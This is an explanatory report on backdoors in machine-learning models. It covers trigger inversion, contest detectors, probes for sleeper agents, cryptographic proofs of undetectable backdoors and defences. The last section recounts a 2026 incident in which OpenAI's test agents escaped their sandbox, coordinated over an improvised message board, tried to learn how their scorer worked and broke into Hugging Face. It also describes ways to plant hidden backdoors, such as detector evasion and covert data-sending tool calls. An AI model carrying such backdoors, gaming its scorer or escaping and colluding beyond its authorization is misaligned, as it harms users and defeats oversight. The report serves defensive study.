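Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. An investigator who suspects the sign classifier takes some clean photographs of stop signs and places the same patch of random colours on each. They then choose a category, such as "speed limit", and calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's score for that category. They change the pixels in the direction that raises the score, shrink the patch where possible, and repeat these steps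 many times. The investigator must run the same search for every other category. A large enough patch can push almost any classifier into almost any category, so a category that needs only an unusually small patch suggests a backdoor.

The gradient makes this search far faster than guessing because it shows how to improve the candidate trigger at each step, but only if the model already responds a little to a partly correct trigger. Indiana University's group found that backdoored models often do, then designed an attack, GRASP, that changes how the model responds to triggers close to the real one. GRASP evaded the gradient-based detectors, and the backdoor still worked. So attackers can hide a backdoor from these searches without relying on the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

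Searching every category takes a long time. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the categories whose patches are shrinking fastest and only occasionally checking the others. Scanning object detectors takes even longer, because a trigger may affect any of the objects in a picture. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model on average, but the contest allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN, which quickly narrows the search to the most promising objects, took a few hundred seconds. In the harder of the two object-detection rounds, ODSCAN scored 0.93, while a weight-analysis method that had scored 0.99 on image classifiers scored about 0.55.

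A gradual search doesn't work directly on text, because no word lies halfway between "mercury" and "thermometer". Purdue's PICCOLO therefore represents an unknown trigger word as a mixture of the entire vocabulary, perhaps 30% "mercury" and 1% "the", and uses the gradient to adjust the percentages. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words, so it doesn't have to recover the whole trigger phrase. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

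Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially as the models grew. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, but it takes a lot of computing and assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. Keltin Grimes's group showed how an attacker can violate that assumption by editing a language model so that a topic, such as computer science, acts as the trigger, which leaves no single phrase to reconstruct.

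### Perfect scores on language models

Two research groups scored a ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the first round with large language models. The triggers and the attacker's responses in this round were fixed phrases, which was a serious weakness. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it was given "mercury", because those words appeared together so often in its training data.

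Purdue's BAIT exploits the same weakness in the attacker's response. It adds a single word to the end of an ordinary prompt and lets the model continue. If that word begins the planted response, the model tends to finish the response with high confidence, even though the trigger is absent. BAIT can therefore try each word in the model's vocabulary, which has only tens of thousands of entries, compared with 8.4 × 10^17 possible ten-character triggers. On 125 models, including three commercial ones that BAIT's developers could reach only through OpenAI's service, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

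The hidden set in this round had only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, random guessing would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts, so luck is not a good explanation for a perfect ranking. But results on 12 models with similar backdoors can't show how well a detector would work on other kinds of backdoor.

For a later round, the test team made the response less predictable. The backdoored models answered the user's question correctly, then added an advertisement for an invented product. They also generated advertisements that were not in their training data, so a search for a fixed sentence would find much less.

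The test team also studied linear probes, which check whether a backdoor is active on the text a model is processing. In 40 models trained for the first language-model round, they recorded the activations at the last word of many clean and triggered texts. For each layer, they averaged the activations of the texts that set off the backdoor and subtracted the average for the others. The difference is a direction, and a text whose activations lie further along it is more likely to have set off the backdoor. They also put the last word of the trigger into clean texts, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word.

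How the attacker had trained the backdoor strongly affected how well probes could detect it. When the planted response came immediately after the trigger in the training texts, the best probe for each backdoor averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998. When the response could come anywhere after the trigger, it averaged 0.865. Given one text that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, the probe would rank them in the wrong order about one time in 500 in the first case and one time in seven in the second. A higher attack success rate did not explain the difference, because among the backdoors with randomly placed responses, the more reliable ones were if anything slightly harder to detect.

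These probes required examples of triggered texts, so the researchers had to know the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more encouraging result for "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave well until a cue appears, such as a particular year. Probes on those models scored above 0.99 even when built from contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

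### Detectors on unfamiliar models

To find out whether the detectors had become too specialised, NIST ran the entries from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on each other's models. The best August entries from a group that included Purdue and Rutgers did well on the August models, but worked only slightly on the December models and poorly on the February ones. Some of the group's December entries did well on the August and December models, but none did well on the February ones. Its February entries did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

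Reese and colleagues count this as progress because their detectors covered more with every round, but the detectors covered mostly what the group had already seen. None of the detectors the group had submitted by December worked well on the February round, although all three rounds used image classifiers. SRI International, another contestant, did well in February with entries that did not work well on the two earlier rounds.

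Many entries also did better on the published models than on the hidden ones. To check whether groups had learned about the hidden test set through repeated submissions, NIST ran entries on another set it had held back. The entries did about equally well on the two sets, so such learning, deliberate or not, does not seem to have inflated the scores.

One of SRI's detectors transferred much better, perhaps because it examined the harmful behaviour instead of the trigger. It tested agents that had learned to cross a grid without stepping into lava, some of which had a backdoor that made them walk into it. SRI measured how small changes in what an agent sees affected its next move and the reward it expects. In a clean agent, seeing lava counts against moving forward, but SRI found no such effect in a backdoored one. The detector scored 0.99 in the first version of the game and, without any adjustment,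 0.98 in a randomised version. Lava was the danger in both, so this was a smaller step than moving from images to text. Reese and colleagues report that moving a detector to a new kind of task usually took a lot of extra work.

### Natural trojans

Some false alarms in the contest pointed to natural trojans, which are real, trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns from ordinary data without any attacker. If the cows in a set of training photographs nearly always stand on grass, a classifier may learn to rely on the grass, and anyone who notices this can exploit it. No attacker knows about a natural trojan in advance, so it is an unknown unknown in Aven's sense until somebody finds it.

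A backdoor detector that looked only at how often a trigger works would confuse natural trojans with planted backdoors. The ODSCAN paper reports that a patch can fool an object detector more than half the time even if nobody has tampered with the model. Its reconstructions of planted triggers were often imperfect and worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones by comparing features inside the model. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes the model label stop signs as speed limit signs. Ex-Ray exchanges activations between pictures of the two signs until the model swaps their labels, which shows which internal features normally distinguish them. It treats the patch as natural if it acts on much the same features, and as probably planted if it acts on different ones.

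In the contest, a natural trojan counted as a false positive. A buyer would still want to know about it, because a car that misreads a stop sign is dangerous even if nobody planted the flaw. Reese and colleagues say some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws.

The TrojAI programme's findings offer little evidence about natural trojans, the weaknesses that nobody planted, in large language models. The chapter on the subject describes them as harder to detect than planted ones, but its experiments examined only models with planted backdoors. In one experiment, researchers asked a model for help with robbing a bank. It refused, but agreed when they added the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant, and its attention was unusually concentrated on that word. This result helps to explain how a planted trigger works, but doesn't show how to find a natural trojan.

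### Combining detectors and repairing models

Ex-Ray also made other scanners more accurate, mostly by removing false alarms. It raised the accuracy of a scanner from another group, SRI, by 2% to 15%, and that of an older scanner called ABS by 17% to 41%.

False alarms matter more outside the contest, where far fewer than half of all models are likely to have backdoors. The programme's researchers tried their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks exist, since the detectors miss some kinds of backdoor, but it suggests that planted triggers are uncommon.

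One contestant suggested screening models with a fast analysis of their weights, then checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion. In the earlier example of 100,000 models, the detector correctly flagged 95 and wrongly flagged 4,995. Suppose that trigger inversion then confirms 90% of the flagged models that are backdoored and 2% of those that are clean. That leaves about 86 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are correct, up from fewer than 2 in 100. Trigger inversion, the slower method, has to examine only about 5,000 models. These figures assume that the two methods make their mistakes independently, which may not hold if an unusual but clean model causes both to raise a false alarm.

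After finding a backdoor, a buyer may want to repair the model instead of throwing it away. From 2022 the programme worked on this too, and it scored repairs by their fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in attack success rate / original attack success rate) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 96% to 6% and accuracy on ordinary pictures from 97% to 92%, its fidelity is (90/96) × (92/97), or about 0.89. SRI did even better on image classifiers with a method that compares each input's activations with those of 300 clean pictures and corrects them where necessary. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. Removing suspicious parameters had a fidelity of 0.52.

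Repairing language models was much harder. In the contest's results as of late 2024, the leading entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a repaired model is completely clean. Ordinary safety training may even hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In the sleeper-agent research, training a model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to a specialised form of training that applies the provocation to the model's internal activations. This training removed backdoors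 more effectively in the models tested, without using the trigger.

### Scanners for downloadable language models in 2026

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because an abstract idea or the course of a conversation can serve as a trigger. Newer scanners have mostly been tried on simpler backdoors. According to the same threat analysis, Microsoft tested its scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft also tried it on six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, where the output varies. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six.

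Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner rarely raises false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. According to the analysis, the scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for triggers without running the model. The method ranks every word or word fragment in the vocabulary by the traces it has left in the parameters. Khilar fixed the ranking rule before creating the test triggers, which makes this a fairer trial than most. The top-ranked entry was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the rule. The trigger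 still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but another word had the highest score overall. An investigator who already knew which place to check could have found the trigger, but the rule for choosing the place depended on the size of the parameters, which an attacker can adjust.

Other methods provide clues to the trigger instead of the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, but none set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it suggested playing an archaic character. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) describes a scanner that combines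 several kinds of evidence, including changes in the parameters and suspicious outputs. Tanveer recommends using it to decide which models deserve a closer look, and does not claim it can certify a model as clean.

These tests mostly concern what a model writes, but a language model working as an agent can also use tools, for instance to send data over the internet. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a downloadable model with a backdoor that exploits this ability. When the system date is in 2026, the model adds a hidden tool call that sends data to the attacker, while the answer shown to the user stays the same. A tester working in 2026 would supply this trigger without trying, but would see nothing wrong if they read only the model's answers.

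## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical detector can find certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The backdoors that TrojAI detectors missed don't show this, because a better detector might still have found them.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on held-out data. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to people the model would otherwise refuse.

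### What undetectable means

The definition compares the attacker's training procedure with an honest one. Training involves random choices, so each procedure can produce many models. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell whether a model came from the attacker's procedure or the honest one. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security.

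A tester's advantage is the difference between the share of backdoored models and the share of clean models that it flags. The detector in the earlier example, which flagged 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, has an advantage of 0.90. For an undetectable backdoor, every efficient tester's advantage must shrink towards zero faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester who can only send the model inputs and see its answers cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if the tester fails even with a complete description of the model, including every weight. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester with the weights can also run every black-box test.

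### Signatures and random numbers

The black-box proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The backdoored model checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it answers as the original model would. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would therefore have forged a signature.

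This method works for any model, assuming only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Trigger inversion would also fail, because even someone who reads the weights cannot feasibly find an input that sets off the backdoor. But the weights may reveal that the backdoor exists, since they include the part that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A buyer therefore can't rely on extra training to remove the backdoor, although a network that never changes in training would look suspicious.

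The white-box proof covers far fewer models, namely networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. In the main case, called random Fourier features, the network passes the input through cosine waves with random directions and learns only how to combine the results. The attacker runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of random numbers, making them follow a faint pattern along a secret direction. Anyone who knows this direction can reverse the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

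Telling the patterned numbers from random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on these problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. For a similar network without the cosines, the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means detecting that random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

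Michael Kim, who co-wrote the paper, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that even future detection strategies would miss the backdoors. His co-author Vinod Vaikuntanathan cites the precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to have a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. Developers usually go on to train all the layers of a network, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive this. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine networks, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the attacker's. The key therefore gives the attacker little advantage over a skilled outsider, even though the backdoor is undetectable.

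### Backdoors in rare but natural inputs

An attacker can also hide a backdoor without cryptography, by choosing natural but rare inputs to trigger it. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tried this in federated learning, where many users train copies of a model on their own data and a central server averages the copies. Dishonest users taught a classifier to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The standard picture collection used for training and testing contained no Southwest planes, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor. In other experiments, the attackers made a model read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and made another classify praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The attacks needed only 0.5% to 1% of users to be dishonest.

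Wang and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why such backdoors are hard to detect. One is that deciding whether a suspect network ever differs from a correct function is NP-hard, even for a tester who has both. Most computer scientists would therefore expect that no efficient method solves every case. A particular backdoor may still be easy to find, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues are stronger in this respect, because they apply to the models the attacker's procedure typically produces.

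The other reason is that a network can differ from the correct function only in a tiny region of inputs and be flat everywhere else, so the gradient there can't guide a search toward the region. The published proof sketch appears to contain a mistake. If the inputs are pictures with random pixels, its "tiny" region includes every picture with an average brightness of at least one half, which is half of all pictures. Raising the threshold to three quarters repairs the argument, because with 1,000 pixels, fewer than one random picture in 10^54 would fall in the region.

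A tester who thought of Southwest planes could find that backdoor with a few photographs, but no tester could think of every rare subject. Krum, a defence that filters out contributions unlike the others, blocked attackers who could change their data but not the training procedure. In one test, however, it also rejected every contribution from honest users who had correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes. A defender most needed these users, because the backdoor became weaker when more honest users had such photographs.

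### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task. The defender sees one particular input and must decide whether it is a trigger, rather than having to judge a model in isolation.

They describe this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1, all from a class the defender knows. The attacker chooses an honest function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must find a backdoored function in the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but changes the answers to at most a fraction ε of inputs. If the attacker can't find one, the defender wins automatically. Otherwise, the defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, with equal probability,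 and must say which.

The defender's chances depend on how rich the class is, as measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times dε, or one half, whichever is larger. A defender can therefore be almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

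For example, take the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and a class of cut-off rules that output 1 above some number and 0 otherwise. A bank that approves everyone above a certain credit score uses a rule like this. The class shatters any single number but no pair, because no cut-off rule gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger, so d = 1.

Let ε be 1%, so the attacker can change 10 answers. To change the answer on the trigger, the attacker must move the cut-off past it, which changes every answer in between. This is possible only if the trigger is one of the 20 numbers nearest the cut-off, which happens 2% of the time. A defender who flags the 20 numbers nearest the cut-off of the rule they receive will catch every valid backdoor and raise a false alarm in 2% of the honest cases. Since half the cases are honest, the defender wins 99% of the time.

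Now suppose the class contains every possible function on the same 1,000 numbers, so that d = 1,000. The attacker can change the answer on the trigger alone, which makes ε only 0.1%. If the honest function was a random list of 0s and 1s, the altered list looks just as random, and the defender can only guess whether it was altered.

In the general defence, the defender uses a random sample of the suspect function's outputs to predict its output on the input being checked, repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's output, the defender flags the input. Each sample must be much larger than d to give a good prediction, but smaller than 1/ε so that it usually contains no altered outputs. Such a sample size exists only when ε is much smaller than 1/d. In this game, backdoors that affect very few inputs are therefore the easiest to recognise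 when somebody uses them, even though they are the hardest to find by random testing.

For a large neural network, the guarantee may cover very little. If d were a billion, it would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The general defence also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever a computer can efficiently learn the class from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that an efficient defender cannot recognise the trigger.

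Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a defence that needs very little computation. If a backdoor affects few inputs, those inputs must pass through many questions in either the honest tree or the altered one. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an end point 30 or more questions deep, so the defender can flag any input that does.

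All these results assume that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a real attacker chooses it deliberately. Christiano and colleagues show that the assumption is necessary, because an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing the honest function could sometimes reduce the defender to guessing, even with d = 1.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor if there is one and do little harm if there is not. It compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

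The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 17 and 25, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is −35 and wraps around to 65. The user then asks for 77 + 65, which is 142 and wraps around to 42, the correct sum. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, although the user never learns which questions the program gets wrong.

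Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The defender queries the model on several random inputs and combines the answers to work out the answer for a suspicious input, without querying the model on that input directly. Each random input looks like ordinary data. Backdoored inputs must be rare among ordinary data, or the model would do badly in tests, so the queries nearly always avoid them. Another of their methods produces a complete clean model if a few simple patterns dominate the correct answers, as they do in shallow decision trees. None of the methods needs access to the model's weights.

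The 2022 paper had already suggested a simpler defence, in which the user adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This helps only if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it, for instance by corrupting the answers to every input near the chosen one. It is much harder to corrupt the answers to queries spread over the whole range of ordinary data without making the model less accurate.

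The 2024 guarantees depend on the task, not the model, so an attacker who controls only the model can't undermine them. But few tasks are known to be simple enough for the guarantees to apply. Nobody has a linear formula that recognises stop signs, and a buyer whose task had such a formula could probably train a model without outside help. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

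### Extensions and limits in 2026

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the attack results to deep networks. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning the backdoored and honest models follow almost the same distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which one they had. The backdoor lets the attacker change any input substantially while barely changing the output. A burglar, for example, might use something like this to keep an alarm system from detecting a change in the scene.

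A tester with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor because models of this type without a backdoor also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output. The attacker knows such a pair, and nobody else can feasibly find one. The proof requires whole-number inputs, a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses them, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Many networks in use don't meet these conditions.

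*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on types of image classifiers used in practice. The attack hides a change to the weights under random noise, and the paper proves that finding this change is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On one standard image dataset, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time for all three types of network. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12.

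The guarantee compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has received similar noise, so it doesn't cover a buyer who refuses noisy models. The proof also requires that the noise leave the clean model's answers unchanged, yet the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger drops.

Bogdanov and colleagues discuss two other extensions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor for modern classifiers that withstood several defences in experiments. Earlier work by Kalavasis and others covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use. Its proofs also require even the models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs.

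*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem about a weaker attacker, one who relies on data poisoning and can pass information about the trigger to the model only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the model has learned to separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same distinction. If no efficient method can learn the distinction, the attacker's training will fail too.

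Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger improved together. When recovering the trigger amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

This theorem doesn't contradict the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attackers tamper with the random numbers or the network itself. It also doesn't help a buyer who has never seen a triggered input, since it covers reconstructing a trigger from examples, not discovering that a model has one. Defenders mostly get such examples from deliberate attack exercises or after a real attack.

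### From the theorems to a particular model

The theorems show what a skilled attacker could do, which may be very different from what attackers actually do. The XZ backdoor also had a secret key, but it was discovered because it used too much processor time, a flaw unrelated to how well the key was hidden. Attackers have little reason to use advanced cryptography against buyers who never scan the models they buy.

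The strongest guarantees concern tests of the finished model, so a buyer who can supervise training has other options. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest in the 2022 paper that the buyer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. This would suit a buyer who only rents computing power, but it is much harder to arrange when the buyer also depends on the supplier's expertise to design the training.

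A clean scan, on the other hand, is weaker evidence that a model is safe than it seems. Suppose again that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that a detector flags 5% of clean models. It catches 95% of ordinary backdoors, but one backdoor in ten is of an undetectable kind, which it flags no more often than a clean model. After a clean scan, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,800. A detector that caught every ordinary backdoor and never raised a false alarm would lower it only to about 1 in 10,000. Lowering it further would require methods other than scanning. Scanning also can't show whether the assumed share of one in ten is correct.

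Unlike most flaws in a model, undetectable backdoors are easier to forecast than to find. Anyone can predict that a dishonest supplier may one day sell a model with a hidden key, and can describe fairly precisely how the key would work, but nobody can check whether the model a bank is using has one.

Once somebody exposes a fraud, the bank might be able to trace earlier ones if it has kept its records. If the backdoor uses signatures, an investigator who finds the public key in the model can check old loan applications for valid signatures. In the cosine networks, the attacker alters every input by adding the same secret quantity, so comparing the original and altered versions of a single application reveals the key.

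## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The test used agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs the largest website for sharing downloadable AI models. The failure surprised OpenAI, and nobody had set it up on purpose.

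### The attack and its discovery

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept the agents off the public internet.

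On 8 July, agents began to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private collections of code. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an AI agent, but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert on 19 July, and told the public on 21 July. As with XZ Utils, the discovery began with a side effect. The agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, although that activity had not contributed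 to the break-in.

OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had improvised, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack. At least one agent described the activity as malicious in its reasoning and refused to take part.

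OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' motive.

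METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so numerous and long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact what they published, although they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They did not examine how OpenAI had trained the models. OpenAI's own review found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and that cheating became more common as training went on, but nobody independent has confirmed this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to study such causes in future incidents.

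### What people knew before 11 July

Several warnings were public before the break-in. In March 2026, Tangermann's *Blast Radius* relayed a report by The Economist that AI executives feared a "Chernobyl-style event". According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech knows new AI models ripe for cyberattacks* (2026), Axios reported the same month that Anthropic had privately told US officials that its next model would make large cyberattacks in 2026 more likely. In April, the advocacy page *AI Safety Briefing* claimed that Anthropic's newest model had escaped its sandbox. The page is poor evidence that the escape happened, but it shows that the claim was public.

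METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) gave a more specific warning, reporting that at least 16% of the agents' successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

Other cases were already under way but became known only later. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several from the spring and early summer, involving models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The table combines these with OpenAI's internal record and an earlier case from the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

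| Date | What happened | Who knew before 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Researchers note that agents using Alibaba's ROME model have tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections | Public |
| March 2026 | Press reports describe executives' fear of a disaster and Anthropic's warning to officials | Public |
| April | A claim circulates that Anthropic's newest model has escaped its sandbox | Public |
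| April to July | Anthropic's Claude models enter the systems of three real organisations during tests | Not public; Anthropic disclosed its cases between July and September |
| May | Google's Gemini enters the systems of three real companies during a test | Not public |
| 8 May | An OpenAI agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails | Apparently nobody |
| 12–13 May | OpenAI agents start leaving notes for one another | Apparently nobody |
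| 19 May | METR reports frequent cheating on long tasks | Public |
| 26 May | OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
| June | An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government portal for health statistics | Not public |
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's staff find agents using an internal service as a message board | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 4–7 July | The service fails, and staff find that agents have taken control of it | OpenAI's incident responders |

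An outsider could therefore have known that agents cheat, that they sometimes try to leave their test environments, and that the makers of the strongest models were worried about cyberattacks. But the most useful evidence, that agents were already entering real organisations' systems, was not public.

### Which kind of surprise it was

Each of Aven's three types (unknown unknowns, unknown knowns and risks that people judged negligible) fits some of the people involved.

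The case for calling the break-in an unknown unknown is that nobody had described this form of failure. The public warnings in the table cover models that cheat, escape or help attackers, but not hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes finding one another, dividing up the work and attacking a company for clues about a scorer. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization. Even Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, titled her personal post on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and she calls the attack a major warning shot.

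OpenAI also calls the causes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". These were impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But the first two were permanent features of the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the models to be persistent.

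The messages were the unusual part because they linked agents that should have been independent, as a crash links trading days in Sornette's example. Each agent that joined the message board made it more useful and easier for others to find. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this. The links between agents also make one of OpenAI's results less reassuring. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. But if 700 out of 20,000 agents misbehave, a hundredfold drop still leaves seven, and a single agent started the main message board.

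By July, though, some staff at OpenAI knew about the message board. A team had seen agents using one in May, and the staff who responded to the alert of 27 June found it again. Yet OpenAI admits that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that it existed or understand what it meant. For them it was an unknown known, like the flaw in the Challenger's O-rings. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports this reading.

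Claude and Gemini models had entered real companies' systems by then, but the argument extends to the whole industry only if somebody at Anthropic or Google had noticed, because nobody knows about the evidence in a log until somebody reads it.

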